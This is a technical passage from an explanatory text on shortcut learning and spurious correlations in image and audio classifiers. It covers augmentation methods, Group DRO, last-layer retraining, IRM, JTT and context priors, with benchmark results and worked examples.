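Replacing the background doesn't change the light on the target, so developers imitate different lighting by multiplying each colour channel of a training image by a random factor and varying the overall exposure. The factors need a wide enough range. For example, the evening sun described earlier raises the ratio of red to blue by a factor of 1.7, but random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 change it by a factor of at most 1.2. Factors between 0.75 and 1.33 would cover the evening sun, but they would also obscure real differences in colour, and they don't change where shadows fall.

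Dyed tissue samples pose a similar problem, because hospitals' stains differ in colour and the colour can correlate with the diagnosis. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the colours of the two dyes while training a network to detect tumours. Accuracy on images from a new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative they tested. A large CLIP model improved less, from 96.0% to 97.1%.

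These results are compatible with the poor performance of colour changes on Waterbirds, where the misleading cue was a scene rather than a tint. The researchers in that test also combined the colour changes with two methods that blend or splice images, so any of the three could have caused the poor result.

### Erasing small objects

If the cue is a logo or a marker in a corner, a network can learn to erase it without being told what it is. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, put a "lens" in front of the classifier and trained the two against each other. The classifier tries to recognise the target, while the lens tries to make it fail by changing a small part of the image. For an image I, the lens produces a map A of where to make changes and a replacement picture R:

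I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I

Training penalizes the lens if it changes more than a set share of the image. The lens therefore learns to alter whichever small feature helps the classifier most, which is often the shortcut.

In one test, each class of small photographs was marked with a dot of a different colour. Accuracy on images without dots was 28.5% with ordinary training and 70.5% with the lens, close to the 75.1% reached by a network trained without dots. The lens helped less with a watermark across pictures of geese and pelicans, raising accuracy only from 52.4% to 61.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

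The method assumes that the real evidence is spread more widely than the cue. If a disease shows as one small spot on an X-ray, the lens might erase the spot. Müller and colleagues found the best allowance, roughly the size of the dot, by testing on clean images, which a developer may not have. They had none for real chest X-rays. Heat maps shifted from highlighting text in the corners to highlighting the lungs, but they don't measure how well the classifier would diagnose new patients.

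### Adding noise

Developers can't cut a voice out of its background as they can a bird, but they can add other backgrounds to it. To mix noise n into a recording s at a signal-to-noise ratio of R decibels, they scale the noise by a factor a:

y = s + a·n, where a = √[P_s / (P_n · 10^(R/10))]

P_s and P_n are the average powers of the speech recording and the noise. If the speech has a power of 0.04, the noise has a power of 0.01 and the desired signal-to-noise ratio is 10 decibels, the noise is multiplied by a = √[0.04 / (0.01 × 10)] ≈ 0.63. This reduces the noise power to 0.004, a tenth of the speech power.

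Adding noise at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio can create a new cue if the program averages the signal's power over the whole clip. If half of a patient's clip is silent, its average power is half that of continuous speech, so the program adds noise that is 3 decibels quieter. The noise level then depends on how much the speaker pauses, which may depend on the diagnosis. Measuring the power only while someone is speaking avoids this.

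Current systems add noise at a wide range of levels. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), which trains models on animal sounds, adds noise to 40% of clips at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 25 decibels. At −10 decibels, the noise has ten times the power of the original recording. The paper also sometimes replaces the animal sound with background noise and changes the label to "absent". *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026) includes clips without any calls so that its bird classifiers learn not to respond to the background alone. Such clips should come from the same places as the clips with calls, or the place will predict whether a bird is present.

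Removing noise is less reliable than adding it. Noise removal gave inconsistent results on dementia recordings. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) added different noise to each class of a speech dataset, and noise removal failed there. The cleaned recordings still contained traces of the noise, along with traces of the cleaning itself.

### Imitating rooms and microphones

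Developers can add echoes by convolving recordings with impulse responses measured in real rooms or calculated for imaginary ones. *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026), on a system that picks one voice out of a mixture, describes applying a room's impulse response to 80% of its training recordings. One in five of these responses came from a simulator set to produce large rooms with extreme echoes. If a recording was made in a real room, convolution adds a second room's echoes without removing the original ones.

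The same operation can imitate microphones. Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation*, used the impulse responses of 66 microphones, including vintage models. They trained on 102,150 one-second clips of acoustic scenes from the main device, A, and about 7,500 from each of five others.

Freq-MixStyle builds on an older idea, mean normalisation, which subtracts each frequency's average over the clip from the log spectrum. This removes the microphone's constant offset. Suppose one microphone gives −50, −40 and −45 decibels at 4 kHz in three frames, and a second one, which is 6 decibels weaker there, gives −56, −46 and −51. After subtraction, both give −5, 5 and 0. The subtraction also removes the average spectrum of the sound itself, such as the steady hum that identifies a bus. It doesn't remove background noise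 or long echoes.

*Improving Acoustic Scene Classification in Low-Resource Conditions* (2024) describes Freq-MixStyle, which normalises each frequency band and then gives it new statistics, mixed from different clips. The resulting average spectrum is plausible but does not always match the microphone that recorded the sound. The table shows accuracy for a convolutional network.

| Training method | Device A | Three unseen devices |
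| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered recordings | 70.8% | 48.3% |
| Random microphone responses | 70.9% | 52.9% |
| Freq-MixStyle | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Both | 69.2% | 59.3% |

The combination raised accuracy on unseen devices by 11 points and lowered it on device A by 1.5. A larger network pretrained on many kinds of recording gained only 3.3 points on unseen devices, and nothing with ten-second clips. The three unseen devices were simulated with impulse responses, which favours a method that trains on such simulations. The combination made little difference to the convolutional network on the other two real devices.

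Microphone responses have remained popular. In the 2025 scene classification competition, six of the 11 teams that beat the baseline used them, including the top two.

### When added variation hides the cue

Editing removes a cue only if the variation it adds is independent of the label and covers the real difference between the recordings.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. The 2024 study on scene classification applies simulated microphone responses only to loud clips, to avoid distorting quiet ones. If most of the quiet clips come from parks, a classifier can learn to associate the lack of a simulated response with parks.

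The background noise in the finished recording must be independent of the label. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* got its best results by adding the noise of every other class to each clip. For example, if happy speech has traffic noise, sad speech has fan noise and angry speech has rain, each clip ends up with all three. Although the added noise depends on the label, the final mixture of noise is the same for every class, provided that the levels match.

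Adding noise to every clip may not hide a difference in file format. Suppose a classifier is meant to tell patients from healthy speakers, and the patients' files contain nothing above 4 kHz while the healthy speakers' files extend to 8 kHz. If the developer adds the same kind of noise to all the files, the patients' upper band contains only noise, while the healthy speakers' upper band still rises and falls with their speech. The noise would hide this difference only if it drowned out the speech above 4 kHz. Removing everything above 4 kHz from all the files would eliminate the difference, but it would also remove much of the sound of "s" and "f".

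The traces that lossy compression leaves in a recording are hard to hide. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026), which tests detectors of fake speech, treats echoes, noise and codecs (the programs that compress sound) as separate distortions. Developers can pass all their training files through randomly chosen codecs to mask these traces, but they can't restore what an earlier codec discarded, and files that were already compressed will carry traces of both codecs.

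Randomising everything can also go too far. Gao and colleagues point out that some features of a site are useful at new sites too. A savanna makes an elephant more likely anywhere, while the number of trees in view doesn't. They analysed a linear model with unlimited data from each of a limited number of sites. Let E be the extra error from ignoring every feature that depends on the site. With 250 sites, 5 useful features, 500 misleading ones, and ten times as much variance between sites as within them, their formulas give:

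- no added variation: at least 0.50 E
- variation in the misleading features only: at most 0.04 E
- variation in all site features: E

Their experiments point the same way, though less dramatically. The table gives macro-F1 at camera traps and microphones that were absent from training.

| Training method | Camera traps | Bird recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Animals or calls pasted onto any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
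| Pasted onto backgrounds from suitable places only | 36.5% | 37.8% |

For birds, a "suitable" background was one from the same geographic region. For camera traps, it was one from a trap that had also photographed that species. This restriction preserves the habitat but makes the method less effective for species with few sites. A species that appears at only one trap can only get that trap's backgrounds, so the species and the trap remain linked in the data.

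## Training methods that discount the context, and what they cost

A developer can leave the recordings unedited and change the training so that it favours rules that also work in unusual contexts. Researchers often test such methods on the Waterbirds dataset, where they know how strongly the context is tied to the label.

### Waterbirds and its worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background.

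| Group | Training images | Share | Background rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

Like the rule that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on, the background rule has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training set when they report average accuracy, so a classifier could mislabel every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points. In the test set, half of each class is on land and half on water, so there are enough exceptions to measure accuracy on them.

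### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over all models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The procedure gives each group a weight, and alternates between updating the weights and updating the network:

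weight_g ← weight_g × exp(step size × loss_g), rescaling so that the weights add up to 1

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, and their losses are 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.5. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.13, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.54, so the last group's loss gets more than half the weight in the next update to the network. A simpler method, upweighting, samples every group equally often throughout training. The table gives Sagawa and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the context is the person's sex.

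| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Upweighting alone provides most of the gain. On 4,795 images with the same mix as the training set, Group DRO would make about 312 errors, compared with about 144 for ordinary training. But if waterbirds on land are the worst group under ordinary training, Group DRO would reduce errors on the 56 images in that group from about 20 to at most 5.

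Group DRO fails if the network fits its training data perfectly, because no group then has a loss left to reduce. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached almost 100% training accuracy in every group, and both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. To do better, group DRO needed a much stronger penalty on large weights or much shorter training. Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its number of training images, because small groups are easier to memorise. On the Waterbirds dataset, C = 2 adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land but 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 84.6% to 90.5%.

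Group DRO also needs a context label for every training image, though the labels can be imperfect. In one CelebA test, the researchers replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, while the right labels gave 86.7% and ordinary training with the same penalty gave 37.8%. But no weighting can help a group with no training images, which is why reweighting did badly on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions.

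### Retraining only the last layer

If a network's earlier layers have learned to recognise the bird, only the weights in its last layer need correcting. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by showing trained networks the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
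| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual background for 50% of birds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Usual background for 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Usual background for 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds could recognise them when the background was removed. The researchers therefore keep the trained network and replace only its last layer, fitting the new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. They repeat this with ten random draws and average the weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

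This performs as well as Group DRO but needs context labels only for the small set, and fitting the layer takes minutes even on a dataset the size of ImageNet. Developers usually take the small set from the validation data, which they hold out to choose their training settings.

The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues used the pairs of digits and vehicles from the earlier work on simplicity bias. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When they matched in every image, it did much worse. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, may also have helped the Waterbirds networks, and a network learning to detect a rare disease wouldn't have that advantage.

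A network sometimes learns a useful feature but discards it before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from all layers, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy.

### Penalising features that depend on the environment

Developers may not know which cue a classifier uses, but they often know which clinic, camera trap or microphone each recording came from. Domain-adversarial training uses these environment labels. It trains a second classifier to identify the environment from the network's features, while the network learns features that make this difficult:

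network's loss = label loss − λ × environment classifier's loss

In adversarial training, the weight λ sets how strongly the network is penalized for features that reveal the recording environment. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) warns that adversarial methods often need explicit labels for the source of bias, and that their competing goals can make training unstable.

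A more basic problem arises when the environment predicts the label. In the cow and camel collection, a classifier whose answers revealed nothing about the ground would have to answer "cow" equally often on grass and on sand. But 95% of the animals on grass are cows and 95% of those on sand are camels, so its accuracy could be at most 55%. Even a perfect animal classifier would fail this requirement, because its answers reveal the likely ground. Applying the penalty separately within each class avoids this problem, but then the method has only 25 cows on sand to learn from.

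Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets a network use features that differ between environments, as long as their link to the label stays the same. Its usual practical form is:

total loss = sum over environments e of [loss_e + λ × (slope_e)²]

Here, slope_e is how fast the loss in environment e would change if someone scaled up all the model's scores slightly. It is zero when the scores already have the best scale for that environment. Suppose the ground indicates the right animal 95% of the time at one site and 75% at another. The best log-odds weights for the ground are 2.94 and 1.10, so a model that uses only the ground is penalized whatever weight it gives it. A shape cue that is right 80% of the time at both sites has a best weight of 1.39 at both, so a model that uses only shape, with that weight, has no penalty.

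If the ground predicted the label correctly 95% of the time at both sites, IRM would have no basis for rejecting it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, notes that IRM doesn't need labels for the shortcut but does need environments in which the shortcut's link to the label varies. Data from two clinics with the same faulty protocol therefore wouldn't be enough.

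These methods give inconsistent results. Janouskova and colleagues list the accuracy of several methods on Spawrious, the dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing. Ordinary training scored 77.5%, IRM 75.5%, and MMD-AAE, which uses adversarial training, 78.8%. CORAL, which makes features vary together in the same way in every environment, reached 89.7%. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that current regularisation methods don't adequately separate causal features from shortcuts.

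### Guessing which images are exceptions

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should mostly be exceptions to it. Just Train Twice (JTT) relies on this to avoid labelling the context. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the training images the first got wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trains JTT's first network for one pass through the data and usually uses a weight of 100. On Waterbirds, a first network that classified purely by background would get exactly the 240 exceptions wrong, and this weight would raise their share of the total from 5% to 84% in the second round.

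A related method, EIIL, splits each class into two artificial environments, choosing the split that maximizes IRM's penalty for the early network. *Peel, Don't Whack* then trains on these environments with Group DRO.

Both methods depend on the early network making its mistakes where the context is misleading. If it makes them mainly on blurred or mislabelled images, JTT will give those images the extra weight instead.

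These methods also depend on context labels more than they seem to. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, with settings chosen using context labels in the validation set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports 83.8% for JTT on Waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT at 40.6% on CelebA without validation labels, below the 44.6% for ordinary training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that, in its tests, even the methods designed to work without context labels used them to select the final model.

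*SAGE* also reports that a method called DISC reached 88.7% on Waterbirds without group labels, compared with 73.2% for ordinary training. But *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that DISC looks for unstable features in a list of predefined concepts. Someone therefore has to put the right concept on the list.

Yang and colleagues found an apparent way to avoid needing validation labels, which is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was then an average of 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points when they used overall accuracy. However, most of those datasets also had classes or contexts of very unequal size. On MetaShift, where the only problem they identified was a spurious correlation, the gaps were 1.5 and 1.9 points, so the advantage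 nearly disappeared. This makes sense, because a classifier that tells cows from camels by the ground is equally accurate on both classes, so its worst-class accuracy is the same as its overall accuracy.

### How much is left after fair tuning

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, trying the same number of settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data has context labels, so Group DRO has to treat each class as a group.

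| Training method | Waterbirds | X-rays from several sites | ImageNet-9 backgrounds | Average of 12 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 69.1% | 50.1% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 57.9% | 77.0% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 59.2% | 76.4% | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 60.8% | 74.4% | 66.2% |

JTT's average was almost the same as ordinary training's. Last-layer retraining did best, but its Waterbirds score probably overstates how well it works. The Waterbirds validation images have balanced backgrounds by design, so retraining on them breaks the link between bird and background even without background labels. Across the benchmark, the methods helped with spurious correlations and unequal classes, but not with contexts that were absent from training. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case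 precision. A larger share of their positive answers was wrong where precision was lowest, which could mean more false alarms in diagnosis.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports mixed results on other benchmarks, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods. This is partly because the results of ordinary training depend on how well it is done. Its reported worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds set is 63.7% in the Group DRO paper, 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' study. On a corrected version of the dataset, Janouskova and colleagues list 80.8% from an earlier paper and 88.5% from their own training, both with a ResNet-50. When a new method beats a published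 baseline by five points, the gain may therefore come from better training settings.

In their own tests, Delzer and Bender imitated a small medical project, with very few exceptions to the correlation in either the training or the validation data. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training set to break the correlation, was the most consistent. With so few exceptions, choosing settings on the validation set was unreliable. Grouping images automatically by their heat maps, to avoid labelling them by hand, also worked poorly. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Group DRO, because the researchers applied it to an already biased network instead of using it from the start.

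### A specialist teacher

Sometimes a developer can clean a few hundred images but not the whole collection. Boland and colleagues train a "teacher" network on a small clean set and use it to guide a "student" that learns from the large biased one. They attach a simple classifier to each of several layers in both networks. The student learns to predict the labels and also to match the teacher's predicted probabilities at those layers:

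student's loss = label loss + sum over layers i of KL(student_i ‖ teacher_i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The researchers added faint noise or a small square to chest X-rays and skin images, so that the cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the images where it appeared. They then compared the share of ill patients detected when the cue matched the diagnosis with the share detected when the cue contradicted it. The table gives the difference between these shares, where 0 means the cue had no effect and 1 is the worst possible result.

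| Training method | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Guiding a student network with a teacher's intermediate layers also worked when the cue, a fixed square in the training X-rays, matched the diagnosis perfectly. The student had an AUC of 0.75 on balanced test images, compared with 0.53 for ordinary training and 0.76 for a network trained without the square. Matching only the teacher's final answers gave 0.64, so guidance at the intermediate layers matters.

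The comparison exaggerates the advantage over Group DRO and JTT, because Boland and colleagues ran both with recommended settings instead of tuning them for these data. Group DRO in particular depends on the right amount of regularisation. Most of the tests used planted cues, which the researchers could exclude from the teacher's images with certainty. The teacher learned from 20% of the images in most experiments, though training it on as few as 56 skin images still reduced the bias considerably. The student's results got noticeably worse when the noise or fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive X-rays. Whoever selects the clean images therefore needs to know which obvious cues to look for.

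### Context as a prior

All these methods treat the context as something to ignore, but it can also be useful evidence. If the appearance of each kind of animal doesn't depend on the ground, Bayes' rule divides the prediction into two parts:

log-odds of cow = ln[P(target | cow) / P(target | camel)] + ln[P(cow | context) / P(camel | context)]

The first term is the evidence from the animal, and the second is a prior, the odds before looking at the animal. Trained networks can behave much like this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores for a Waterbirds image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

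The link between ground and animal helps if it still holds where people use the classifier. Suppose half the pictures are clear and show the right shape 99% of the time, while half are blurred and show it 70% of the time. The ground matched the animal in 90% of the training images, so its weight is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. A clear shape has a weight of 4.60 and a blurred one 0.85, so when shape and ground disagree, the classifier follows the shape in clear pictures and the ground in blurred ones.

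| Ground matches the animal at deployment | Target alone | Target with the training prior | Target with a corrected prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 84.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 84.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 54.5% | 94.5% |

With the training prior, context improves accuracy as long as the ground is more reliable than the blurred shapes. When the ground's reliability falls below 70%, context lowers accuracy, but only on the blurred pictures. With a corrected prior, using context is never less accurate than using the target alone, but correcting the prior requires knowing how common each animal is in each context at the new site.

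Janouskova and colleagues cite neuroscientific work from the 1990s to support the claim that people also use the surroundings to identify objects in cluttered or ambiguous scenes. Some of that work is only indirect evidence. For example, a 1998 study by Chun and Jiang is about how remembered layouts guide attention, so it concerns where people look more than how they identify objects. A study of image classifiers by Taesiri and colleagues, which Janouskova and colleagues also cite, gives a more direct argument for using context. In that study, a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong.

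In species identification, the place and date can supply the prior directly. A swift is unlikely in a British recording from January, however much a faint call resembles one. A list of species by place and month is easy to replace when the recorder moves, unlike a prior hidden in a network's weights. Janouskova and colleagues describe another study, in which Picek and colleagues used time and location to help recognise individual animals. That approach needs accurate records of both and a hand-built model of the context.

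The surroundings can help identify fungi, since many species grow only in certain conditions. In a comparison by Janouskova and colleagues, a ConvNeXt trained and tested on cropped photographs of fungi scored 45.0%, while one trained on whole photographs scored 47.6%. The crops may also have left out useful parts of the fungus, because the detector used for cropping was less precise on these images.

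### Recognising the object first

Janouskova and colleagues' own method, RCOR, keeps the context but gives the object a chance to overrule it:

1. A general detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each an "objectness" score w, which measures how much the box looks like a complete object.
2. A classifier labels each crop with a confidence p. The method keeps the crop with the highest w × p.
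3. A classifier also labels the whole image. Its confidence is multiplied by the highest objectness score in the image, and the method uses the crop's label only if the crop's w × p is higher.

In one example, CLIP labelled a crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole image "car" with 80%, and the method correctly chose "car". In another, CLIP labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole image "tennis ball" with 89%, and the method correctly chose "apple".

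| Test and model | Whole image | Crop | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, SigLIP2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds, SigLIP2 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ObjectNet, SigLIP2 | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Fungi, ConvNeXt | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Spawrious, ConvNeXt | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

On the first four tests, the combination beat both of its parts, although the researchers attribute some of the gain to having two predictions instead of one. On Spawrious, the classifier for whole images had learned to rely on the backgrounds and was often confidently wrong, so adding it back lowered the score by 11 points. Comparing confidences works only if a misleading context makes the classifier less confident, but a classifier that has learned a shortcut tends to become more confident.

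### Remove the context or model it?

Janouskova and colleagues object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious. Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes sampling-induced from world-induced correlations, which settles many of these cases. A clinic's microphone has no lasting connection with disease, so there is no useful prior to model. Waterbirds do spend their time on water, and a classifier that ignores this will make avoidable mistakes on blurred birds.

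The rest of the disagreement is about which errors matter. On the Waterbirds figures, Group DRO makes about 168 more mistakes overall but about 15 fewer on waterbirds on land. That is a poor tradeoff for an app that names birds for walkers, but it may suit a wildlife survey looking for species outside their usual range, because the unusual pictures are the reason for collecting the data.

A classifier that uses the context can also lead a doctor to count it twice. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are twice as high on one ward as elsewhere, and the X-ray itself doubles them again. A classifier that uses both facts will report a fourfold increase. A doctor who knows about the ward and takes the whole increase as evidence from the lungs will double it again, to eightfold. If the classifier reported the evidence from the lungs separately, the doctor could account for the ward once, and a hospital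 with different patients could apply its own prior.
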